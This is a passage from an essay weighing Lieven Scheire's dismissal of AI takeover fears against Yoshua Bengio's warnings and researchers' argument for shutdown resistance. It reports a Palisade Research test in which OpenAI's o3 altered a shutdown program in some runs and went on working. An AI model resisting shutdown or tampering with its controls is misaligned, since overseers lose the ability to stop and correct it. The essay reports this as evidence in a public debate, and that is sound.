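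Baert and Walraven have a reasonable case about the companies' motives, but a warning can be good for business and also be true. Some warnings also come from outside business, and marketing is a poor explanation for those of Yoshua Bengio, an academic who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. Two months before Baert's lecture, Bengio told Deckmyn (2023), in *Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen* ("I did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough"), that AI systems could be smarter than people within ten years, and that trying to imitate human intelligence might have been a big mistake.

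Scheire thinks people have the wrong picture of AI. He told What's On that they are fixated on the Terminator and feel reassured as long as they see no glowing red eyes, while developers train AI to trade on the stock market and companies sell military drones with facial recognition. He says the drive to dominate is a product of human evolution and that software does not have it: "Your PC is not angry when you turn it off." Coeckelbergh agrees and calls an AI takeover a myth, arguing that people still control the technology and that intelligence does not automatically bring power.

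The remark about the PC is true, but researchers who worry about losing control of AI argue that a machine doesn't need to be angry to resist being switched off. In their view, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can't finish the job once it is off. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down partway through. In some runs the model altered the shutdown program and carried on. The test was artificial and far from a takeover, but it is evidence that software can resist being turned off without an aggressive instinct.

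Scheire thinks the real danger probably lies where nobody is looking, perhaps in a trivial glitch with massive consequences. His view is closer to the researchers' worry than his jokes about the Terminator suggest.

At the end of the Bristol show, Scheire told the audience that it is right to be worried about AI, and that knowledge helps people worry about the right things. Some of them may remember only the reassuring part. Sarah Edwards, who reviewed the Worcester performance in *Lieven Scheire – Artificial Intelligence*, found it "surprisingly reassuring" and concluded that understanding is the best antidote to fears of a robot takeover. Understanding does make the technology less mysterious, but Bengio, who understands neural networks about as well as anyone alive, became more worried.
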